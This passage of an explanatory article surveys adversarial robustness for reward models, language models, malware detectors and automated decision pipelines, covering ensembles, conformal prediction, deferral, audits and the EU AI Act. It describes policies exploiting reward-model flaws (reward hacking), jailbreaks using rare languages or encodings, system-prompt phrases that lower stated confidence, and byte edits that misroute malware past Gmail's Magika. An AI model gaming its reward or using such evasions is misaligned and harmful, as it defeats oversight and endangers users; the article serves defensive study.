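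*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, September 2026) proposed a scaling law that includes the amount of preference data as well as the KL divergence. The researchers used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their law explained 97 to 99% of the variation in the results. A developer could use such a law to estimate how far to optimise with a given number of comparisons, but the experiments still used a model's preferences in place of people's.

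### Ensembles and adversarial training of reward models

One defence is to score each answer with several reward models and use the lowest score. In the earlier example, if three models each had an independent flaw that affected one answer in 1,000, only one answer in a billion would fool all three. If they shared the same flaw, the ensemble would not help. In 2023, Eisenstein and colleagues found that real ensembles reduced the exploitation of reward models but did not eliminate it, because models trained on similar data make similar errors.

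*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) uses disagreement between reward models to find their errors. It trains a policy to write answers that one reward model scores highly but that are unlike ordinary answers. An answer counts as unusual if the models' disagreement about it is at least 1.96 standard deviations above their average disagreement about a normal policy's answers. If that average is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.5, an answer needs a disagreement of about 2.0. The selected answers then become training examples for the reward model.

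This resembles ACET, which trained image classifiers on the noise images that made them most confident. It is a more direct remedy than adding random examples, because training also pushes a policy toward the answers with the highest scores. But the method can miss errors that all the reward models share, as an ensemble can, because an answer they overrate equally would not pass the disagreement test.

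### Mismatched generalisation

A language model first learns from a large share of the public web, then from a much smaller set of examples that teach it which requests to refuse. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, used the term "mismatched generalisation" for failures that occur because the second stage covers fewer kinds of input than the first. A model may have learned enough of a rare language or an unusual text encoding to understand a request, but never have seen an example of refusing one written that way. It may then answer a request that it would refuse in plain English.

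Unfamiliar inputs usually caused the image classifiers to give wrong answers. Here the model can interpret the request and answer it competently, and only its training to refuse fails to carry over. A detector that compares the request with the web text used in the first stage of training might classify it as familiar. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued that making models larger would not solve the problem and could create new openings, since a more capable model can interpret more forms of request. They concluded that safety training has to be as broad as the model's abilities.

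### Attacks on stated confidence

Many language models do not reveal the probabilities behind their answers, so users ask them to state a confidence in words, such as "B, 80%". Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested whether small changes to a question could lower this number. If $C$ is the stated confidence, the attack looks for an altered question $\hat{X}$ that solves

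$$\min_{\hat{X}} C(\hat{X}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{Sim}(X, \hat{X}) > \tau,$$

where $\text{Sim}$ measures similarity in meaning to the original question $X$ and $\tau$ is the lowest similarity allowed. The changes included typing errors, synonyms, and swapped or missing words. Unlike the calibration attacks on image classifiers, these attacks did not have to leave the answer unchanged.

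The table gives results for GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. The attack replaced, swapped or removed words.

| How the model gives its confidence | Mean confidence before | Mean confidence after | Right answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer | 94.1% | 93.4% | 21.6% | 50.7% |
| After reasoning step by step | 92.2% | 90.1% | 19.0% | 60.8% |
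| For each step, then overall | 68.8% | 58.7% | 28.1% | 72.3% |
| Averaged over several reasoned answers | 93.2% | 89.7% | 22.0% | 55.8% |

In the first row, more than a fifth of the right answers changed, while average confidence stayed almost the same. The confidence score would therefore have given little warning to a user who saw only the answer to the altered question. But some of these changes may be reasonable, since removing a word can change a question's meaning.

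The model was also badly calibrated before the attack. Its stated confidence was 94.1%, while the percentages in the first row are consistent with 125 right answers out of 200, an accuracy of 62.5%. When asked for its confidence at each step, the model was about 67% accurate and 68.8% confident. But the attack also had its largest effect on confidence with this method.

Obadinma and Zhu report that average confidence fell by up to 30% and that as many as 100% of right answers changed. One of the 100% results came from adding typing errors to questions for Llama-3-8B, a small open model. The published percentages suggest that the model had originally answered only seven of 200 questions correctly, so the 100% probably refers to just seven answers. When the same model gave a confidence for each step, typing errors changed only 8.8% of its right answers.

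The researchers also found phrases that lowered confidence on many different questions when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. Someone who tampered with those instructions could affect every later user. Most of the defences they tried didn't help or made the problem worse. They tested mainly GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-8B, with checks on GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. All four models are old by late 2026 standards, so the figures are a poor guide to the calibration of current models.

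Even if a newer model is well calibrated on a standard test, we cannot infer from this how it will behave on unfamiliar questions, as Xie and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments showed.

### Limits of the comparison with images

An image attack can combine thousands of changes that are each too small to see. In text, the smallest possible change replaces a whole character or word, so there is no equivalent of changing a pixel value by 0.007. The linear argument for images therefore does not apply directly to text, and neither do perceptual manifolds, which rely on moving smoothly through the space of inputs. An attacker can still make progress by trial and error, as the attacks on stated confidence did.

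Because text is discrete, a defender can sometimes check every permitted change. If a question has 20 words, each with ten acceptable synonyms, there are 19,200 ways to replace one or two of them, and a computer could test them all. With exactly five replacements, there are about 1.6 billion. Setting a limit on changes that preserves the right answer is also harder, because adding "not" to a long question changes one word and can reverse the correct reply, while a complete rewording may leave it the same.

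The concept of distance from the training data applies better to Go programs and reward models than to chatbots. KataGo's training games are recorded, so researchers can check how often rings of stones appear in them. A reward model usually learns from answers by a known policy, and KL divergence measures how far a later policy has moved from that one. Because KL divergence is an average over many answers, it doesn't limit how unusual any single answer can be. If a policy always gives one answer that the original gave with probability 1 in 1,000, its KL divergence is only 6.9. Gao and colleagues also warn that small, targeted changes can alter behaviour substantially while KL divergence stays small.

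For a language model trained on much of the web, almost any text resembles something in the training data, which outsiders usually cannot inspect. The model is also trained in several stages on different data. A question in a rare language may be ordinary in the first stage, uncommon in the data used to train the reward model, and absent from the examples of refusals. Whether the question is out-of-distribution depends on which stage produced the behaviour that a user relies on.

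## What follows for automated decision pipelines

Many organisations let a model decide routine cases without human review. Lenders approve loans this way, and email services deliver attachments. They usually use the model's confidence to choose which cases it handles alone, so anything that distorts that confidence can also change the decisions.

### Four uses of confidence

The simplest design acts on the model's answer when its confidence is at or above a threshold $t$, and refers the case to a person otherwise. If a wrong automatic decision costs $c_e$ and a review costs $c_r$, acting alone is cheaper as long as the expected cost of an error is below the cost of a review. The break-even threshold is

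$$t = 1 - \frac{c_r}{c_e}.$$

If an error costs £200 and a review costs £4, the confidence threshold $t$ is 0.98. This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes and that the model is calibrated. If answers at 0.98 confidence are right only 90% of the time, accepting one without review saves £4 but costs £20 in expected errors.

A cascade first runs a model that uses little compute, then sends only the uncertain cases to a model that uses more. If the first model uses 1 unit of compute per case, the second uses 50, and 90% of cases need only the first, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 6 units per case instead of 50. Some cascades use the first model as a router, which chooses a specialist model for each case.

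Operators may also retrain a model on the cases it accepted, using its own answers as labels, because human labeling is slow and expensive. Each design can fail in several ways.

| Use of confidence | Under attack | Under shift | Under both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | The attacker raises confidence in a wrong answer | More errors score above the old threshold | Smaller changes are enough, and ordinary errors hide the attacks |
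| Referral to a person | The attacker lowers confidence to fill the queue | Harmless new cases fill the queue | Reviewers have less time for each attack that reaches them |
| Cascade | A harmful case stops at the cheap model | The cheap model settles new kinds of case that it misjudges | The costly model sees few of the cases that need it |
| Retraining on accepted cases | Successful attacks become training examples | The model's errors on new data become labels | The next model treats both as normal |

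### An illustrative pipeline

In a hypothetical example, a pipeline receives 100,000 cases a day, approves 80,000 automatically and refers 20,000 to people. Of the automatic approvals, 800 (1%) are wrong. An attacker then gets another 180 cases approved each day.

The error rate among automatic approvals rises only from 1.00% to 1.22%. A random audit of 1% of them checks about 800 cases and finds about eight ordinary errors and two attacks. On some days it finds no attacks at all, with probability

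$$(1 - 0.01)^{180} = 0.16.$$

If auditors can recognise an attack on sight, they will probably find one within two days. If the attacks look like ordinary mistakes, the auditors have to notice that the daily count of mistakes has risen from about eight to about ten. That count varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the accumulated excess takes about ten days to reach two standard deviations, by which time 1,800 attacks have succeeded.

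Suppose a distribution shift then raises the ordinary error rate to 3%. If the 180 successes came from 750 attempts, the attacker's success rate was 24%. In OODRobustBench, an attacker could flip 24% of the leading CIFAR-10 model's correct answers on unshifted images and 42% on shifted ones. At the higher rate, the same 750 attempts would produce 315 successes.

| Condition | Ordinary errors approved | Attacks approved | Errors found by a 1% audit |
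|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 800 | 0 | 8 |
| Attack | 800 | 180 | 10 |
| Shift | 2,400 | 0 | 24 |
| Both | 2,400 | 315 | 27 |

In the last row, the attacks add three errors to a daily count that varies by about five. An operator who had noticed the shift could easily attribute all 27 errors to it.

Retraining on approved cases would make things worse. The 180 attacks are only 0.2% of the day's approvals, but suppose they share some feature with 20 honest cases. Then 90% of the new training examples with that feature have the wrong label, and the retrained model learns to approve cases that have it.

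An attacker can also lower the model's confidence. Suppose someone submits 5,000 extra harmless cases a day, altered to make the model unsure about them. Reviewers now receive 25,000 cases a day, and if they can handle only 20,000, they are two and a half days behind after ten days. The operator might lower the threshold to clear the queue. If that approves 5,000 more uncertain cases a day and 10% of them are wrong, it adds 500 errors a day, more than the first attack caused. Sehwag and colleagues' attack on a commercial moderation service could have flooded reviewers this way. Because the attacker must control many inputs, this approach suits someone with thousands of accounts better than a single loan applicant.

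### Malware detectors under drift

Malware detection combines both problems, because attackers cause much of the shift by changing their programs to avoid detection. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) trained standard models on Android apps from 2013 and 2014, then tested them on apps from later years without updating them. The table gives their results for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees. F1 combines the share of alarms that are right with the share of malware caught.

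| Test data | F1 | Malware missed | Harmless apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016 and 2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

Results varied widely from year to year, but the last column shows that false alarms fell as the detector got worse. An operator who judged it by complaints about blocked apps would have thought it was improving.

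Operators update their detectors in practice. Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, simulated a service that retrains every month on 400 newly labelled Android apps. They compared 16 combinations of classifier and confidence score over the 30 months to December 2024. In a separate test of abstention, the service referred about 400 apps a month to analysts, an average of 11.7% of arrivals.

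The confidence scores predicted errors poorly. The best one placed 30.6% of a month's errors among its 400 most uncertain apps, compared with 11.7% for a random choice, so more than two thirds of the errors were outside the group that analysts would check first. One score, based on distance from the training data, performed worst on the apps it ranked as safest to decide automatically. Among the 1% it ranked safest, 16.8% of the answers were wrong, about twice the typical overall error rate of 8.1%.

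Abstention lowered F1 among the accepted apps for nine of the 16 scores. This can happen when the detector is uncertain mainly about malware it has caught. Suppose it catches 60 malicious apps, misses 40 and flags 20 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.67. If it then refers 25 of the catches and five of the misses to analysts, F1 on the remaining apps falls to 0.56. The apps handled automatically are less well protected, but the whole service is not necessarily worse, because analysts may still catch the 25.

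Every method lost between 0.8 and 1.6 points of F1 a month. Herzog and colleagues found no such decline on two older datasets, so the rate of decline depends on the data. A detector's confidence score can also become less reliable while its F1 improves. On one of the older datasets, a detector's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its confidence score's AUROC for telling wrong answers from right ones fell from 0.76 to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing.

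None of these tests included a deliberate attack on the model. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows malware detector that adapts to new malware each month using 500 labelled examples. Each month, between 27% and 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

They used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) alters the detector's input, an image made from the program's bytes. It needs full access to the model, and the altered image may not correspond to any working program. MalGuise edits the program itself. It reroutes function calls through added code that does nothing harmful or useful, and keeps the edits that most reduce the detector's score. The table gives the share of previously detected malware that then escaped detection.

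| Defence | PGD, budget 2/255 | MalGuise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13% |
| Best training against PGD | 3.2% | No consistent improvement |
| Training against MalGuise on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% |

Training against one attack did not protect against the other, and protection also depended on the attack budget. When the PGD budget rose to 8/255, the best detector trained at 2/255 missed an average of 70% of the altered malware at one common setting. The 13% figure for MalGuise is the better guide to practical risk because the edited programs still run, but it varies greatly with the detector. In a test by Li and colleagues, MalGuise succeeded more than 90% of the time against a model that reads raw bytes.

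Operators often watch for drift by comparing a model's recent outputs with older ones. Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection*, found that an attacker with full access could make small changes without triggering an alarm from this kind of monitoring. They also found that larger changes fooled the classifier more often but were easier to notice.

### A misrouted attachment

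Gmail's malware checks use a cascade with a router. Running every specialist scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so a small network called Magika helps identify the file type and send the file to the right scanner. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked this router in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. If Magika misclassifies a malicious PDF as another file type, the scanner built to find malicious PDFs may never examine it.

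Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of a file, whatever its size. Its weights were public and identical to those in Gmail, so the researchers could compute gradients and use them to choose which bytes to change. They limited the changes to places such as comments and file names, where edits do not break the file.

| Attack | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, file may break | 5 | 90% |
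| Full access, file still works | 13 | 90% |
| Attack built on one retrained copy of the model | 10 | 35% |
| Well-resourced attack on the defended model | 50 | 20% |

The third row overstates the protection Google would have gained just by retraining the network and keeping the new weights private, because attacks built on several retrained copies at once succeeded much more often. Google has since deployed the defended model in the last row.

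The researchers also got a malicious PDF through Gmail's full pipeline, but under favourable conditions. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed, and removed its .pdf extension because Gmail appeared to send files with that extension straight to the PDF scanner. This single demonstration shows that an attacker can defeat a cascade without fooling its strongest model, but it does not give a success rate for the full system.

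### Medical referral

A diagnostic network that refers uncertain cases to a doctor faces ordinary distribution shift whenever a new hospital starts using it. In the earlier disease-test example, a result of 0.95 should have been 0.50 where the disease was rarer. A rule that refers only results below 0.90 would accept these results, and half of them would be wrong.

Alhamoud and colleagues' tissue-sample results suggest that moving a network to a new hospital can also make it much easier to attack, with too little loss of accuracy to reveal the problem. The study did not include a referral rule, and an attacker would need access to the images and a motive, such as insurance fraud. For most hospitals, the change in patients and equipment is a more likely problem than an attack.

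### Models that control actions

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and answers in words, which other software can turn into actions. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on PaliGemma 2, a small open vision-language model. The prompt asks whether to stop or go, and the image shows a red traffic light. The attacker has full access to the model and changes the image's pixels to raise the logit for "go" above the logit for "stop". The last column is calculated from these two logits, excluding all other words.

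| Step | Logit for "stop" | Logit for "go" | Probability of "go" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.1 | 11.8 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 0.985 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 13.7 | 0.9997 |

A rule to request help when confidence fell below 0.95 would have triggered at step 4, when the answer was still right, but not at step 8, when it was wrong. The attack can also produce answers the designers never planned for, such as "eject", which the model gave when that was the attack's target.

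The attacker in the demonstration controlled every pixel, so it does not show that a sticker can make a car run a red light. When NVIDIA restricted the changes to a small patch, the attack became so sensitive to placement and lighting that a printed version was unlikely to work. An attacker can make a patch more reliable by varying its position and brightness while searching for an effective pattern. Software agents that read screenshots may be easier targets, since a banner advertisement appears in the screenshot without camera noise or shadows.

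### How real attackers work

Most of these attacks came from researchers, and some security specialists doubt that criminals would bother with them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argued that papers on defending against small perturbations mostly studied "toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but viewers will tolerate heavy cropping or a recording of a television screen. A malware author only needs the program to run. Neither of them needs to make changes that are too small to see.

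Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that real attackers use simple tactics, so security teams give defences against adversarial examples low priority. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument for network intrusion detection systems, since outsiders cannot see their gradients and usually cannot query them. It considers blind changes to the traffic the most practical attack. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world cases and finds that many involve little risk, for example because academics carried out the attack and nobody else had a clear reason to.

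The recorded evidence mostly supports this view of attackers' methods. In a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues reported finding no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures. They then obtained data from the working phishing detector in the study that NIST describes. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. Some of the others used tricks known for decades.

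Attackers can also search for adversarial examples without gradients. In a 2021 competition to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, both relying only on their knowledge of phishing. According to *Trident* (2026), malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, which is a black-box attack by trial and error.

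Small-perturbation robustness is therefore a poor measure of security for many systems, as the critics say. But their evidence gives little reason to trust confidence thresholds. The phishing attackers produced many out-of-distribution inputs without any mathematics, and confidence is least reliable on such inputs. Referral worked in this case because the detector was uncertain and people checked the pages. However, the data came only from those pages, and a phishing page that the detector confidently passed would not have reached the queue. An incident database has a similar gap, since a victim who never discovers an evasion cannot report it.

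Using gradients can also be the easier way to attack a pipeline. Nasr and colleagues point out that hiding malware from a specialist scanner is laborious, whereas changing 13 bytes to mislead Magika took only public weights and a standard search method. That attack was authorised research, so it shows that such an attack was possible but is not evidence that criminals used it.

### Conformal prediction

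Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The usual version needs $n$ calibration cases with known labels. For each one it computes a score, $s_i = 1 - p_{y_i}(x_i)$, which is high when the model gave the right class a low probability. It then sorts the scores and takes the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ as a threshold $q$. For a new input, the set contains every class whose score is low enough:

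$$C(x) = \{k : 1 - p_k(x) \leq q\}, \qquad P\bigl(Y \in C(X)\bigr) \geq 1 - \alpha.$$

With 99 calibration cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.70, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.30. A pipeline can act alone when the set contains exactly one class and refer the case otherwise.

The guarantee is attractive because it holds even when the model is not calibrated, but it requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. A distribution shift breaks this condition, and so does an attacker who alters only the new cases.

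Even without a shift, the guarantee applies to all cases together, so the error rate can be higher among the cases the pipeline decides alone. Suppose 60 of 100 prediction sets contain one class, which the pipeline accepts automatically, and 40 contain several. If ten of the single-class sets are wrong and all the larger sets include the right answer, coverage is the guaranteed 90%, but 17% of the automatic decisions are wrong.

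An attacker can exploit the single-class rule. If a small change to the input lowers the right class's probability to 0.01 and raises a wrong class's to 0.99, the set contains only the wrong class and the pipeline acts on it.

Robust versions allow for this by making the sets larger. If no permitted change can move a score by more than $\Delta$, they include every class whose score is at most $q + \Delta$. The right class had a score of at most $q$ before the attack with probability $1 - \alpha$, and in those cases it stays in the set afterwards. With $q = 0.70$ and $\Delta = 0.20$, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.10 instead of 0.30. More sets then contain several classes, which leads to more referrals.

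Finding a small but valid $\Delta$ is difficult. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses networks whose outputs cannot change faster than a known rate. It also shows how to keep the ordinary, smaller sets and calculate how far their coverage could fall, for every perturbation budget at once. In the example, if 82% of calibration scores are at most 0.50, an attack that moves scores by up to 0.20 should leave coverage at roughly 82% or more. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) uses random noise instead. Its robust sets kept their coverage on attacked CIFAR-10 images, where the coverage of ordinary sets broke down.

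Another approach is to attack the calibration cases too. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) relates the strength of that attack to the coverage that remains under a real attack. An operator still has to guess how strong the real attack will be. All these methods also assume that the unaltered inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration data, so they do not handle an attack combined with distribution shift.

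Conformal methods have had mixed results under drift. Herzog and colleagues tested 16 scores, four of which came from conformal methods. Abstaining based on these four raised F1 among accepted apps by 6 to 7 points, more than with any other score. But the four scores became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, and did so faster than the underlying classifiers. For one score, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.61 over the period, while the underlying classifier's fell from 0.72 to 0.65.

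### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold ignores how good the reviewer is. Learning to defer trains a system to compare the two. If $h(x)$ is the probability that the reviewer gets case $x$ right and $c$ is the cost of a review, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the system should refer the case when

$$h(x) - c > \max_k p_k(x).$$

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.85 for both images and $c$ is 0.02. The system refers a sharp image that a doctor reads correctly 95% of the time, but keeps a blurred one that the doctor reads correctly 80% of the time.

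This makes better use of reviewers under normal conditions but does not remove the weakness. An attacker who raises the model's confidence on the sharp image to 0.99 prevents it from being sent to a reviewer. After a shift, the estimate of $h(x)$ may be out of date too, and overloaded reviewers make more mistakes than estimated. SelectiveNet, which also learned which cases to reject, accepted nearly all its errors when Galil and El-Yaniv attacked it.

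Drift can cause similar problems without an attacker. DRMD, a malware detector that learns to classify and to reject at the same time, had the highest F1 of the methods Herzog and colleagues compared, at 43.5%. Yet 13.0% of the answers in its most confident 1% were wrong, a higher error rate than for its answers as a whole.

### Independent checks and random audits

Several checks protect a pipeline only if they fail on different inputs, as with ensembles of reward models. Attacks on Magika carried over between retrained copies, so a second network of the same design, trained on similar data, is not an independent check. Gmail's rule about file extensions is closer to independent because changing the bytes inside a file does not affect it, but an attacker could get around it by removing the extension.

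Apruzzese and colleagues describe a stronger arrangement in Facebook's spam detection, which uses layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers aim to block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system's response is delayed and depends on several layers, so an attacker learns less from each attempt.

Random audits have an advantage that confidence-based review lacks. An attacker cannot avoid them by changing the confidence, because they ignore it. Their weakness is rare attacks. To have a 95% chance of sampling at least one of $m$ successful attacks, an operator has to audit a share

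$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/m}$$

of the approved cases. For the 180 attacks in the illustrative pipeline, this is 1.7%, or about 1,300 cases a day. For ten attacks it is 26%, or about 21,000 cases, more than the whole daily review queue. Audits suit attacks that have to succeed many times to pay off. If a single success would be disastrous, the system needs a check before it acts.

### Refitting thresholds and watching for drift

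Operators can also refit the threshold regularly. In Herzog and colleagues' simulation, the service reset it every month, using the previous six months of scores, to refer about 400 apps. The target was 11.7% of apps, but the average share referred ranged from 8.9% to 23.6%, depending on which score the service used, and the highest share would have given analysts about twice the planned work.

An attacker can also shift a threshold that the operator fits to recent scores without labels. If the attacker submits thousands of low-confidence cases, they fill the referral quota, and the refitted threshold lets more of the other cases through. This is the same flooding attack, except that the system lowers the threshold automatically.

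Measuring the error rate directly would avoid the problem, but *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that the true labels of malware usually arrive late. Some monitors therefore work without labels for new data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, built one for models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. The monitor briefly retrains part of the model to change its original answers on a new batch while staying correct on a set of labelled examples. Doing both is easier when the new batch differs from familiar data, so an unusually low loss on the labelled examples triggers an alarm.

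In tests on 14 datasets, the monitor matched or beat existing methods at detecting harmful shifts and raised fewer false alarms for harmless ones. If the operator calibrates it on $K$ familiar batches at level $\alpha$, the false alarm rate is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, or 6% with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 99$. This guarantee assumes that whole batches are exchangeable, much as conformal prediction assumes exchangeable data. The guarantee of detection is weaker because it applies only to very severe shifts, and Nguyen and colleagues found that its main condition did not hold on any of the ten datasets where they checked it. A batch alarm also comes too late for decisions that the pipeline has already carried out.

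### Standards and law

NIST's 2025 taxonomy is voluntary guidance and sets no required level of robustness. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities, which helps an operator specify what a system has to withstand. It discusses three main mitigations for altered inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. According to the taxonomy, these involve trade-offs with accuracy and the amount of computation required.

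The European Union's AI Act is binding, and its Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must state accuracy figures in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, they must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including inputs designed to make a model fail. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs, which is relevant to retraining on accepted cases. The article sets no numerical targets and does not mention calibration.

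These duties do not apply yet. A July 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Providers that follow harmonised European standards can gain a legal presumption that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on quality management had appeared by then. The rest were still in development, so a lender preparing for December 2027 had no harmonised standard for how much robustness Article 15 requires.
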